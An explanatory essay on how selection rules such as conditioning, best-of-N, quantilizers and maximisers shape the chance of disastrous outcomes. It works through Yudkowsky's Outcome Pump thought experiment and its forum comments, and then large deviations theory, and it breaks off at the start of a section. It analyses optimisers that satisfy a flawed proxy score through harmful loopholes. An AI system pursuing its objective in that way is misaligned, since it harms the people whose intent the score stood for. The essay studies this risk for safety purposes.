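# Rare outcomes of optimisation: which failures are likely, and which are merely possible

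## What is the outcome distribution of an optimising process?

An optimising process searches through possible outcomes for one that does well by some standard. Examples include natural selection, chess programs and the training of neural networks. There is usually more than one way to reach the goal, and although most may be unsurprising, a few may be disastrous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives the example of an AI system with the goal of curing cancer, which could lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other terminal illness. The probability of such a result depends on facts about the process that people often leave unstated.

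A small example illustrates those facts. Suppose a process chooses among 1,000 options, all equally likely before selection. Of these, 900 miss the goal and score 0, 99 reach it in an ordinary way and score 10, and one reaches it disastrously and scores 100. How often does the process choose the disastrous option?

### One set of options, several answers

The **base distribution** gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes before any selection for the goal. Here it consists of 1,000 equally likely options. A **selection rule** turns the base distribution into an **outcome distribution**, the probabilities after selection. The example above specifies the options and their scores but not the selection rule, and the answer ranges from 1% to 100% depending on the rule.

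One simple rule is to discard every failure and keep any success, which is called **conditioning** on success. The conditional probability of A given B is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of B. If success has probability 0.1, and success with disaster has probability 0.001, the chance of disaster given success is 0.001 / 0.1, or 1%. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that resets time until a wish comes true. In its simplest setting, the device conditions on the wish coming true.

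The **odds** of one outcome against another are the ratio of their probabilities. The odds of ordinary success against disaster are 99 to 1 both before and after conditioning, because conditioning removes the failures without changing the relative probabilities of the other outcomes. A rule that keeps different outcomes with different probabilities can shift the odds. Yudkowsky's device can reset 99% of the futures in which a coin lands heads and only 1% of those in which it lands tails, which moves the odds on tails from 1:1 to 99:1. If a device of that kind kept each of the 1,000 options with a probability proportional to its score, the 99 ordinary successes would have a total weight of 990 and the disaster a weight of 100, so the disaster would occur about 9% of the time.

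**Best-of-N** draws N samples from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. Engineers use it with language models, where the base distribution is the model's probabilities over possible responses. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives its exact outcome distribution. The probability that the chosen sample has a given score is the probability that a single sample scores at or below that level, raised to the power N, minus the probability that a single sample scores strictly below it, also raised to the power N. The formula assumes that no two outcomes tie, so here it applies to the three score levels and not to the individual options. For the disaster it gives 1 − 0.999^N, which is about 1% for ten samples and 63% for a thousand. A thousand samples can still miss the one disastrous option because they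 are independent and can repeat.

A **quantilizer** draws at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by score. A **maximiser** always returns the option with the highest score, so if that option is a disaster, it returns the disaster every time. The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* treats the maximiser as the limiting case of a quantilizer, with q = 0.

| Selection rule | Misses the goal | Ordinary success | Disaster |
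|---|---|---|---|
| None (base distribution) | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Conditioning on success | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Best-of-10 | 34.9% | 64.1% | 1.0% |
| Best-of-100 | under 0.01% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Best-of-1,000 | practically 0% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Maximiser | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Best-of-10 and conditioning both produce the disaster about 1% of the time, but best-of-10 finds no success at all a third of the time. Among its successes, 1.5% are disasters, because when both kinds of success turn up in the same ten draws, it picks the disaster, which scores higher.

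So the phrase "the optimiser's solution" has no definite meaning until we state both the selection rule and the base distribution. Suppose that the disaster starts out a hundred times less likely than each of the other options. Conditioning on success now produces it about 0.01% of the time, and best-of-1,000 produces it about 1% of the time instead of 63%. The maximiser still chooses the disaster as long as it is among the options, however small its probability. This is why an argument about maximisers can be badly wrong when applied to processes that sample.

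Stating a base distribution for a real process is often the hard part. For quantilizers, MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them, and warns that results depend strongly on the choice of base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* asks for a base distribution that one could sample many times without ever getting a bad output, but says that nobody knows how to write one down explicitly. A commenter on the 2023 post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* claims that figuring out the default distribution is basically the entire problem. The commenter gives the example of a taco, which is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so whether getting one is a feat depends on the starting probabilities.

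### How far selection has moved the probabilities

It helps to have a single number for the strength of selection, so that one can compare rules as different as conditioning and best-of-N. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or **KL divergence**, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another. Call the outcome distribution P and the base distribution Q. For each outcome x, take the logarithm of P(x)/Q(x), then average these logarithms using the probabilities in P:

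D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

If you flip a fair coin twice and keep heads when either flip shows heads, the probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The divergence from the base distribution is ¾ · log₂(1.5) + ¼ · log₂(0.5), or about 0.19 bits. With more flips, the probability of heads approaches 1 and the divergence approaches 1 bit. Beirami and colleagues work through this case and find that the divergence never exceeds 1 bit, however many flips there are. Extra flips eventually make little difference because half the base distribution already has the top score.

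The measure depends on which distribution you start from. Going from a fair coin to one that always lands heads gives a divergence of one bit, but going the other way gives an infinite divergence, because the starting coin never lands tails and reweighting can't turn a probability of zero into one half.

On the 1,000 options, best-of-10 shifts the distribution by about 1.3 bits, conditioning on success by 3.3, best-of-1,000 by 6.6 and the maximiser by 10.0. Conditioning therefore selects much harder than best-of-10 on this measure, yet it returns the disaster equally often, because its extra bits come from removing failures. A divergence limits how far the chance of disaster can rise, but the actual chance within that limit depends on what the rule selects for.

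### Improbable, high-scoring and harmful

The disaster in the example is improbable, high-scoring and harmful. These properties are easy to conflate when one option has all three, and conflating them causes a good deal of confusion about optimisation.

How improbable an outcome is depends on how one groups the outcomes. The disastrous option has a probability of 0.1%, but so does each of the 99 ordinary ones. Similarly, any particular sequence of thirty coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion, yet every thirty flips produce one such sequence. Ordinary success looks common only because it has many versions and nobody cares which one turns up. An **ordinary resolution** is a way of meeting the goal that was already fairly common before selection, counting all its versions together.

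*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes measuring the optimisation behind an outcome by the probability of doing at least as well without any optimisation. The measure, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one over that probability, so it depends on how the outcome ranks among the alternatives. In the example, 100 of the 1,000 options do at least as well as an ordinary success, which makes an ordinary success worth 3.3 bits. No other option does as well as the disaster, which makes the disaster worth 10 bits. An improbable, random-looking sequence of coin flips gets no special score unless somebody had a reason to prefer it.

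Neither quantity measures harm. A brilliant and harmless top option would also be worth 10 bits. An **extreme outcome** is an outcome far out in the tail of the base distribution, whether or not it is harmful. Common outcomes can also be harmful. Some of the 900 failures might injure somebody, since a score of 0 doesn't rule out harm.

All the selection rules above favour outcomes according to their scores. If the disaster scored 10 instead of 100 but was just as harmful, a maximiser that breaks ties at random would return it 1% of the time instead of always, and so would best-of-1,000. The alarming numbers in the table depend on the assumption that the worst option also has the highest score, which someone has to argue for in any real case.

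### Flawed scores and their tails

One reason a bad outcome might score well is that the score is only a stand-in for what people want. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the **proxy score**, the measurable quantity that a process selects for, as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. An ordinary success in the example might have a true value of 10 and no error. If the disaster's true value is −1,000, its score of 100 contains an error of 1,100.

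One process that Kwa and colleagues study conditions on the proxy score reaching some threshold, which they suggest could describe an agent that takes a random acceptable action. The threshold then matters a great deal. In the example, a threshold of 10 gives the disaster 1% of the time, but a threshold of 11 always gives it, because nothing else scores that high. Few real score distributions drop off so sharply. Whether raising the threshold brings in mostly value or mostly error depends on how quickly large amounts of each become rare.

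The **tail** of a distribution describes how the probability of exceeding a value shrinks as that value grows. A distribution is **light-tailed** if this probability falls at least exponentially fast. In an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the chance of exceeding 10 is about 1 in 22,000 and the chance of exceeding 20 is about 1 in 485 million. A distribution is **heavy-tailed** if the probability falls more slowly than any exponential. Pareto distributions, which economists often fit to large fortunes, are heavy-tailed. In a Pareto distribution where the chance of exceeding x is 1/x² for x above 1, the chance of exceeding 10 is 1 in 100 and the chance of exceeding 20 is 1 in 400. Moving from 10 to 20 therefore divides the probability by only 4, compared with about 22,000 in the exponential distribution.

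Kwa and colleagues formally define a distribution as heavy-tailed if e^(tx) · Pr(X > x) grows without limit as x grows, for every positive t. This means that the tail shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential. A finite set of options can't meet this condition, because it has a largest value and the probability of exceeding that value is zero. The 1,000 options therefore have no heavy tail in this strict sense, and neither do the outputs of a language model with a limited input length. To include such cases, Kwa and colleagues count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed when it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers.

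### Two meanings of "dominant"

The dominant failure can mean either the one that happens most often or the one with the greatest **expected harm**, which is the probability of a failure multiplied by the harm it does. Failure here includes both missing the goal and reaching it with disastrous results.

Ranking failures by frequency and ranking them by expected harm can give opposite answers for the same process. Best-of-10 misses the goal 34.9% of the time and returns the disaster 1.0% of the time, so missing the goal is about 35 times as common. If missing the goal does 1 unit of harm and the disaster does 1,000, missing the goal contributes 0.35 units of expected harm and the disaster contributes about 10. The disaster ranks first by expected harm whenever it is more than about 35 times as bad as missing the goal. Two people who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about which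 failure deserves attention, if one thinks the disaster is 20 times as bad as missing the goal and the other thinks it is 1,000 times as bad.

According to MIRI's account, Jessica Taylor's guarantee for quantilizers limits expected cost relative to the base distribution. If every failure has the same cost, the guarantee limits how often failures occur in the same way.

A failure can also dominate in both senses without being likely. Under best-of-100, the process misses the goal in fewer than three of every 100,000 runs and returns the disaster in 9.5% of all runs. The disaster therefore accounts for almost all failures and almost all of the expected harm, though about 90% of runs still end in an ordinary success.

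## Would a wish-granting time machine rescue the woman or blow up the building?

In the main thought experiment in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, your elderly mother is inside a burning building. You are in a wheelchair and can't go in after her, and nobody is near enough to hear you shout. But you are carrying an Outcome Pump, the device that resets time until a wish comes true. It has no mind, doesn't take instructions in English and can't break the laws of physics.

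The device also accepts graded wishes, in the form of a **future function** that assigns each possible outcome a probability of a reset. You hold up a photograph so that the scanners can identify your mother, and you make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. When you press Enter, the gas main under the building explodes and throws her shattered body away from the centre at high speed.

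The device has an Emergency Regret Button on its side. Every future function automatically gives a reset probability of nearly 1 to any future in which you press it. You reach for the button, but a burning beam falls from the sky and flattens you before you can press it.

Yudkowsky then patches the function so that a reset is also almost certain whenever the building's materials end up spread over too large a volume. This time your mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. He argues that more patches would still leave other routes open, since nobody can foresee every path to the goal. He concludes that with this device "No wish is safe", because a safe wish would have to contain an entire human morality.

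The idea appeared earlier in fiction. In the comments under *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a reader recalls a story about a chemical that, because of time travel, had to get wet. People poured water on it if they liked how things had turned out, at some risk that a hurricane would form and soak it instead. Another reader identifies the source as Isaac Asimov's stories about thiotimoline, an imaginary substance that dissolves before the water reaches it.

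Yudkowsky doesn't give the probabilities that determine whether the explosion is the natural result of the wish, though the story of the fire makes it look that way.

### How resets change the odds

Suppose that outcome x has probability b(x) without the device, and that the future function gives it reset probability r(x). In any single run of the future, x happens and escapes a reset with probability b(x)(1 − r(x)). If a reset does occur, the next run has the same chances as the first. Adding up the chances that x survives on the first run, the second run and so on gives a geometric series, whose total is

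P(x) = b(x)(1 − r(x)) / Σ b(y)(1 − r(y))

An outcome's new weight is its base probability multiplied by its **keep probability**, 1 − r(x), which is its chance of escaping a reset. Dividing by the sum over all possible outcomes only makes the weights add up to 1. In the essay, physicists say that futures containing a reset are inconsistent and never happen. The same formula applies in that case, because it depends only on the relative weights of the futures that remain.

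The rule reproduces the 99-to-1 odds on tails in Yudkowsky's coin example, because the weights are 0.5 × 0.01 for heads and 0.5 × 0.99 for tails.

His other example is a mysterious machine that spits out money. The reset probability is 99.999999% for a $10 payout and 99.99999% for a $100 payout, so the keep probabilities are one in 100 million and one in 10 million. Yudkowsky writes that a function like this tends to give an outcome that is as high as possible, but these probabilities only make $100 ten times more likely relative to $10 than it was before. If the machine used to pay $100 a thousandth as often as $10, it will now pay it a hundredth as often. The $100 payout becomes more likely than the $10 one only if it was originally less than ten times rarer. In general, the function favours higher payouts only if the keep probability rises faster than the base probability falls.

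### Rescues are commoner than explosions

A commenter whom others in the thread call Thomas thinks the essay is wrong because firefighters rescue people from burning buildings far more often than buildings explode and throw people out. He argues that the device will therefore produce an explosion only if the future function strongly favours one. He thinks only wishes with a very low prior probability are unsafe.

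He gives two example future functions. The first checks after 20 minutes whether your mother is more than 100 metres from the building, and resets with probability 0.999 if she isn't. The second makes the same check after 5 seconds, and resets with probability 0.999999 if she isn't. He doesn't give base probabilities, so the ones in this table are invented.

| Outcome after 20 minutes | Base probability | Keep probability | Final probability |
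|---|---|---|---|
| Rescuers take her over 100 metres away | 0.3 | 1 | 93.6% |
| She dies in a fall and someone takes her body over 100 metres away | 0.02 | 1 | 6.2% |
| An explosion throws her over 100 metres | 0.000001 | 1 | 3 in a million |
| She is still within 100 metres | 0.679999 | 0.001 | 0.2% |

The device roughly triples the probability of both a rescue and an explosion, though the explosion remains negligible. On these numbers, the harm to worry about is a fatal fall, which is 20,000 times as likely as the explosion. The function depends only on how far away the woman is, so it treats her the same whether she is alive or dead, and the odds of a rescue against a fatal fall stay at 15 to 1.

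A 6% chance of a fatal fall is hardly safe, but without the device there was a 68% chance that the woman would still be in or near the building after 20 minutes. One commenter hopes he would use the device if he had no other way of getting his mother out, since it would at least offer a chance of a good result. "No wish is safe" is true here if a safe wish means one that can't go wrong, but most people in that position ought to make the wish anyway.

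Under the 5-second wish, your mother would have to average at least 72 kilometres per hour to get 100 metres away, and no firefighter can carry her that fast. Suppose an explosion that throws her far enough in time has a base probability of one in a billion, and a freak rescue that leaves her unharmed has one of one in a trillion. The explosion is now 1,000 times as likely as the rescue and makes up 99.9% of the successes, as Thomas's argument would suggest.

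This wish usually fails, leaving the woman near the building. That outcome has a base probability of almost 1 and a keep probability of one in a million, which gives it 1,000 times the weight of the explosion. It therefore happens about 99.9% of the time, the explosion about 0.1% of the time, and the rescue about once in a million wishes. To make the explosion as likely as failure, you would have to raise the reset probability for failure to 0.999999999. If failure were always reset, the explosion would happen 99.9% of the time.

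The thiotimoline story works in a similar way. According to the reader who recalled it, you could do real damage only by locking the chemical in a very strong safe. The safe stops anyone from wetting the chemical in the ordinary way, by pouring water on it, and that leaves the hurricane, just as a 5-second deadline rules out a rescue by firefighters. The same reader notices a plot hole: the most likely way for the chemical to get wet is that nobody locked it in the safe.

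Thomas's conclusion needs some tightening, because a wish is dangerous when there are few good ways to grant it relative to bad ones. Thirty heads in a row is extremely improbable, yet nearly every way of granting that wish is harmless. A very common outcome can also be bad: in a building where fatal falls outnumber rescues, the 20-minute wish would usually kill the woman. His claim does hold for rare disasters. When a wish comes true about a third of the time anyway, conditioning on it can at most triple the probability of anything else, so it can't make a one-in-a-million explosion likely.

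Yudkowsky's case for the explosion relies more on the limits of people's imagination than on probability. He argues that people think the wish is safe because they never consider plans they find abhorrent. His evidence comes from biology, where some early researchers expected selection for small populations to produce restraint in breeding. When experimenters applied that selection, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. This shows that people overlook solutions they wouldn't use themselves, but not that selection finds improbable ones, because cannibalism seems to have come easily enough to the animals.

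### When distance counts

The two functions that Thomas proposes treat all distances beyond 100 metres alike, whereas the one in the story continues to reward extra distance, though Yudkowsky doesn't say how steeply. With the base probabilities from the table, a rescue is 300,000 times as likely as an explosion before the function is applied, so an explosion becomes the likelier result only if the function is more than 300,000 times as likely to keep an explosion as to keep a rescue.

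Suppose your mother ends up 5 metres from the building's centre if she stays inside, 15 metres if she falls, 50 metres if somebody rescues her and 200 metres if the building explodes. Suppose also that the probability of the machine keeping an outcome is proportional to some power of that distance and reaches 1 at 200 metres.

| Outcome | Distance | First power | Fourth power | Tenth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
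| Stays inside | 5 m | 18.2% | 0.02% | practically 0% |
| Fatal fall | 15 m | 1.6% | 0.05% | practically 0% |
| Rescue | 50 m | 80.2% | 99.8% | 22.2% |
| Explosion | 200 m | 0.001% | 0.09% | 77.8% |

When the keep probability is proportional to distance, the explosion gets four times as much weight as the rescue per unit of base probability. That is far too little to make the explosion more likely than the rescue, and the main danger is that she stays inside. The fourth power works best of the three, because futures in which she stays inside or falls become rarer much faster than explosions become more common. The ninth power multiplies the explosion's relative weight by 262,144, which is still slightly too little. The tenth multiplies it by about a million, which makes the explosion more likely than the rescue.

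An exponential function can much more easily make the explosion likelier than rescue. If the keep probability rises tenfold with every 10 metres, the explosion's extra 150 metres multiply its relative weight by 10¹⁵. So a graded wish could produce the explosion in the story, but only if the function grows very steeply with distance or rescue was extremely unlikely to begin with.

The second possibility fits the rest of the story better. After the patch removes the explosion, your mother dies in a fall. Any power of distance steep enough to make explosions likelier than rescues would also penalise a fall that leaves her at the foot of the wall, so with the numbers above, the patched wish would almost always bring a rescue. This order of events makes more sense if no rescuers are near. Yudkowsky does say that nobody would hear you shout, but he also has you look around for the fire truck.

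### Patches and buttons

We can use the same arithmetic to value a patch. In the 20-minute wish, a patch against explosions removes a 3-in-a-million chance of an explosion. The most useful patch, which is against fatal falls, raises the probability of rescue from 93.6% to 99.8%.

Another commenter on the essay similarly objects that because the device favours probable events, adding conditions such as "uninjured", "mentally sound" and "low velocity" should eventually make the right solutions much more probable than the wrong ones. Yudkowsky fears that the list of patches would grow into a giant table recording your judgment of every possible path through time. But most of that table is unnecessary if the rare accidents, even an endless list of them, have a tiny total probability. This doesn't help with the 5-second wish. If you rule out the gas explosion, the most likely way to fulfil that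 wish is some other freak event, which you probably didn't think to forbid.

This doesn't affect the essay's broader point. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky writes that the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, or how much information it takes to specify them. A wish for your mother to be 100 metres away in 20 minutes contains very little of that information. With the invented numbers, the wish usually turns out well because the firefighters already want her to live, and their values shape the base distribution. That help is missing when the wish is for something firefighters can't bring about.

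The Regret Button is more useful than the story suggests. If you would press it after 99% of fatal falls in the 20-minute wish, the probability of a fatal fall drops from 6.2% to about 0.07%. If one explosion in ten would kill or disable you before you could press it, the button makes explosions ten times rarer, and in nearly every explosion that remains, something has stopped you from pressing it, as the falling beam does in the story. For the button to fail as it does in the story, the future function must give explosions so much weight that a tenfold reduction hardly matters.

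On the LessWrong forum, quinesie proposes an "Outcome Pump 2.0" that resets the universe unless somebody presses an "Accept Outcome" button within a set time. Others reply that this only guarantees that the button gets pressed. A cosmic ray could flip a bit, or a building could collapse on you and a brick could land on the button.

The less likely a good outcome was, the more the brick matters. If you would accept any rescue, rescues have a base probability of 0.3, and each other future has a one-in-a-million chance of an accidental press, then accidental presses account for only about 2 in a million of the final outcomes. If the only outcome you would accept has a base probability of one in a trillion, accidental presses outnumber deliberate ones by a million to one. Commenters under *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* suggest a PIN or a long password, which would make accidents rarer. One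 admits that this leaves odder possibilities, such as a strange kind of stroke that makes you type the PIN, or a person with a gun who forces you to.

### What does the device draw its futures from?

The argument so far depends entirely on the base probabilities, and the strongest objections to it concern where Thomas gets them. His first critic thought the essay was about a malicious genie that looks for loopholes, but withdrew that objection after a commenter addressed as Richard pointed out that the device reruns events until the outcome occurs.

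The critic then makes a better argument, that the device samples outcomes according to physics, whatever you expect. In a fully deterministic universe every rerun would go the same way, so the critic thinks the device must rely on quantum randomness. Thomas agrees that your expectations don't matter and says he also had quantum randomness in mind. He thinks his argument still holds unless the building was practically certain to kill your mother, or already contained something with a significant chance of exploding. But he isn't sure how much quantum randomness can change within five minutes.

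That uncertainty matters a great deal. The 0.3 chance of rescue in the table is a figure one might get from fire statistics, which group together fires that can look identical from outside. Suppose physics has almost entirely determined the next 20 minutes by the time you press Enter. In 30% of such fires a rescue is already on its way, in 2% your mother is going to fall, and in nearly all the rest she is going to stay where she is. Suppose that in a fire of this last sort, the chance that quantum noise gets her out by any route is one in 10¹⁵. With a reset probability of 0.999, staying where she is has a weight of about 0.001 and all the successes together have a weight of 10⁻¹⁵, so she almost certainly stays.

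On the critic's account, the device leaves the overall chance of rescue at 30% instead of raising it to 94%, and it doesn't blow up the building. The wish is useless, and it becomes dangerous only if you push the reset probability so close to 1 that the device has to produce one of the one-in-10¹⁵ successes. The critic's argument therefore undermines Thomas's optimism about the 20-minute wish, but it doesn't show that the wish would cause the explosion Yudkowsky described.

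The essay's wording leans towards Thomas's view. Yudkowsky gives the coin its ordinary odds of 1 to 1, and he suggests that with a powerful enough device, aliens might coincidentally turn up in the neighbourhood. One commenter observes that aliens who arrive at that exact moment might have set out a thousand years ago, so quantum noise after you press Enter can't be the only thing that varies. The commenter proposes that the device samples from what your expectations *should* be, given everything you have observed, which would make something like the fire statistics relevant again.

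The commenter who defended patching also claims that the timing of the request doesn't matter. If the device rules out every future that would lead to a reset, the firefighters may have left five minutes before the request, after seeing smoke on the skyline. By the same logic, perhaps nobody ever discovered the device, because a world containing it is improbable, given all the unlikely wishes it would have to grant. The base probability of a rescue depends on the moment to which time resets, which Yudkowsky never specifies.

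Thomas's critic also guesses that the device might produce whichever future requires the particles to move the least. That would tend to mean an explosion, since making a fire engine arrive earlier would require many more changes. Another reply disputes this, arguing that small changes have large effects in sensitive systems, so the device might instead corrupt its own sensors, change the firefighters' minds about when to leave, or make your mother decide to jump.

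The critic thinks that brains are redundant enough that changing a decision would mean moving a lot of matter. The response is that neurons are very small compared with a hole in a gas pipe, and that the escaping gas would still have to explode in a way that threw the woman clear of the building. The critic had in mind something subtler than a hole, such as a tiny local rise in temperature that starts a chain reaction, but he concedes that he can't prove any of it.

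Nobody in the exchange calculates a probability, and Yudkowsky's description doesn't include the rule about moving particles as little as possible. That rule also leaves out how many ways each result could happen, which affects whether a rare event comes from one large accident or many small coincidences. The exchange does show that fire statistics are a poor guide once a wish has ruled out the usual outcomes. One reply suggests that the fault here lies in building a machine that samples from a bizarre distribution, and that the wish is hardly to blame. The critic answers that physics itself is such a distribution.

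The suggestion about sensors is the easiest to check against the numbers, because the device reacts only to what its sensors report. Suppose that once in every million runs they wrongly report that your mother is far away. In the 20-minute wish, this adds about 2 chances in a million. In the 5-second wish with a guaranteed reset, a false report is 1,000 times as likely as the explosion and accounts for 99.9% of the results, in which the device stops with your mother still inside. A commenter who designs a version without time travel similarly concludes that it becomes unreliable when the desired event is about as improbable as a sensor error, and can't do the job at all when the event is much less probable than that.

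### When the device breaks first

In Yudkowsky's story, if you enter a proposition that is too unlikely, the time machine will break down before the outcome occurs. This follows from the reset rule, because a broken machine can't reset anything, so any run in which it breaks survives.

Let f be the probability that the device breaks during a run, and let A be the sum of all the weights, Σ b(y)(1 − r(y)), which is the chance that a working device lets a run stand. The device breaks before it lets any run stand with probability

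f / (f + (1 − f)A)

If the device breaks once in every 10,000 runs, it fails on the 20-minute wish about 0.03% of the time. On the 5-second wish, if the reset is certain and the sensors never err, it grants the wish only about once in 100,000 attempts and breaks in all the others. On the tenth-power distance wish, it breaks about 99% of the time, and the probability of the explosion drops from 78% to about 1%. The money machine requires even more runs. If it only ever paid $10, the device would need 100 million runs on average to get one that it didn't reset.

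If the device breaks, the fire continues as it would have without it, and your mother has the same chance of rescue as before. In the 5-second wish, that is far better for her than the wish being granted.

The failure rate f also means that no outcome can become more than 1/f times as likely as it was at the start, however you write the future function. If f is one in 10,000, an explosion with a base probability of one in a billion can never become likelier than one in 100,000. A quantilizer has a similar limit by design, and one commenter under *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* suggests adding a failsafe random source to the Outcome Pump to limit how improbable an event it can cause. This would block nearly all extreme wishes while hardly affecting ordinary ones.

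Making the device more reliable therefore makes it more dangerous. Another commenter suggests running pumps in groups of two or three, each set to reset if another fails. If three pumps break independently, each once in 10,000 runs, all three break in the same run only once in a trillion. The one-in-a-billion explosion is then more likely than all three pumps breaking. If the sensors are perfect and the reset is certain to happen, the 5-second wish produces the explosion 99.8% of the time.

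Three devices near the same fire probably wouldn't fail independently, and the commenter realises that an outside threat could destroy all of them if they were close together. Spreading ten pumps around the world would solve that problem. But if the wish were improbable enough, the most likely way to avoid a reset would then be for something to destroy all ten at once. The commenter wonders whether this would lead to an astronomical threat big enough to kill the planet.

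## Does an improbable result come from many small deviations or one large one?

**Large deviations theory** is the branch of probability that studies how improbable rare events are and how they come about. *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics* (Burenev, Cloete and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 1938 result by Harald Cramér, a statistician who became interested in the subject through insurance claims. An insurer can have a ruinous year because thousands of customers each claim slightly more than usual, or because one customer makes an enormous claim. Similarly, a device that brings about a very unlikely rescue from a burning building could do so through many small pieces of luck or one freak event.

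The theory's basic principle is that when a rare event happens, it almost always happens in the least unlikely way. Suppose two routes lead to the same result, and each needs n separate pieces of luck. Route A has probability e^(−0.10n) and route B has probability e^(−0.11n). When n is 100, route A accounts for 73% of the successes. When n is 1,000, it accounts for all but about one in 22,000, though success by either route is then extremely unlikely.

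The mathematical version of this is that a sum of exponentially small terms is about as large as its largest term. Burenev and colleagues call it the Laplace principle. *The relation of bias with risk in empirically constrained inferences* (2025) applies it to causes and effects. To find how improbable an effect is, you look for the most probable cause that would produce it.

### A thousand dice

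Suppose you roll 1,000 fair dice and they average at least 4.5. The expected average is 3.5, so the total is at least 4,500 instead of about 3,500, which is at least 18.5 standard deviations too high. What combination of rolls most likely produced that total?

All sequences of 1,000 rolls are equally likely, so no individual sequence is the least unlikely way to reach 4.5. We have to compare groups of sequences, and the natural way to group them is by how often each face appears. **Sanov's theorem** gives the probability of each group. If you make n independent draws from a base distribution Q, the probability that the results appear in proportions P is roughly

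Pr(proportions P) ≈ e^(−n·D(P‖Q))

where D is the KL divergence in nats. If many different proportions would do, the one with the smallest divergence determines the exponent. Burenev and colleagues note that the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann did the same calculation for the energies of gas particles 80 years before Sanov.

All the mixes in this table average 4.5:

| Mix of faces | Divergence per roll | Probability in 1,000 rolls |
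|---|---|---|
| 5.4% ones, 7.9% twos, 11.4% threes, 16.5% fours, 24.0% fives, 34.7% sixes | 0.178 nats | about e^(−178) |
| 50% sixes, 10% of each other face | 0.294 nats | about e^(−294) |
| 50% fours, 50% fives | 1.099 nats | about e^(−1,099) |

The mix in the top row has the smallest divergence of any mix that averages at least 4.5. It is about 10⁵⁰ times as likely as the mix with 50% sixes, so a run that reaches 4.5 will almost certainly have a mix close to this one.

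**Cramér's theorem** deals with the average directly. As n grows,

−(1/n) log Pr(average ≥ a) → I(a)

The function I is the **rate function**, and there are two ways to calculate it:

I(a) = min D(P‖Q) over all P with mean at least a = max over λ ≥ 0 of [λa − log E(e^(λX))]

Here X is a single draw from Q and E denotes expected value. For the dice, the maximum is at λ = 0.371. The average of e^(0.371k) over the six faces k is about 4.44, so the rate is 0.371 × 4.5 − log 4.44, or about 0.178.

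*The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (Yu, 2022) proves the theorem using KL divergence. Conditioning on success gives a distribution over whole sequences whose divergence from the original is exactly −log Pr(success) nats. This divergence must be at least n times the smallest divergence that would give a single draw the required mean, which gives an upper bound on the probability of success. The lower bound comes from considering dice loaded to average very slightly more than 4.5. A long run of them nearly always succeeds, so the divergence needed for success can't be much larger than that of the loaded dice.

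The best mix gives face k a weight proportional to e^(0.371k), so each face is about 1.45 times as likely as the one below it. *A Comment on the Tsallis Maximum Entropy Principle* gives the general rule that when there are finitely many outcomes and you condition on their average, the proportions take exponential weights of this kind.

The **Gibbs conditioning principle** goes further. Given that the average is at least a, any fixed number of the draws behave more and more like independent draws from

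P*(x) = Q(x) e^(λx) / E(e^(λX))

as the total number of draws grows. The successful dice therefore look like 1,000 independent rolls of one loaded die. *Entropy, concentration, and learning* (2024) calls this a profound idea, because conditioning makes the rolls depend on one another, since other rolls have to make up for a low one, yet the approximation contains no dependence at all.

If you watched only a few of these dice, you probably wouldn't notice anything odd. Each roll provides 0.178 nats of evidence on average that the die is loaded, so it takes about 13 rolls to multiply the odds of loaded dice over fair ones by ten. The extremely improbable total comes from individually ordinary rolls. *Clustering of large deviations events in heavy-tailed moving average processes* (2025) calls this the "conspiracy" principle, in which small changes to each input add up to a large effect.

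For normally distributed draws, Burenev and colleagues find that if you keep only the runs with a required average, the draws in those runs roughly follow the original bell curve, shifted to centre on that average. *A Gibbs Conditional theorem under extreme deviation* (2016) finds that the draws still behave alike when the required average grows without limit.

### How far past the threshold?

Sets of dice that reach the required total of 4,500 exceed it by only about 2 on average, even though 4,500 is 1,000 more than the usual total. The total is exactly 4,500 in about 31% of successes and more than 4,510 in under 2%, because just above 4,500 each extra point makes a total about 31% less likely.

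The **mean excess** measures this overshoot for any distribution. It is the average amount by which a variable exceeds a threshold t, given that it does exceed it:

e(t) = E(X − t | X > t)

The table compares a standard normal variable, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with an exponential variable and a Pareto variable. A Pareto variable with index a exceeds x with probability 1/x^a, for x above 1. Its mean excess over a threshold t is t/(a − 1) when a is above 1, so it equals the threshold when a is 2.

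| Threshold | Standard normal | Exponential, mean 1 | Pareto, index 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 1 | 8 |

A standard normal variable averages about 4.2 when it exceeds 4, while the Pareto variable averages 8. As the threshold rises, the average overshoot shrinks for the normal variable, stays constant for the exponential one and grows for the Pareto one.

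When the base distribution is light-tailed, conditioning on a result above some threshold usually gives one barely above it. If you wish for someone to be more than 100 metres away and distances have a light tail, they will probably end up just past 100 metres. A result far beyond the threshold requires a heavy tail or a selection rule that keeps rewarding extra distance.

### The single big jump

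No die can land on 1,000, so the dice can't illustrate an improbable total caused by one extreme value. Two variables without an upper limit are enough to show the difference.

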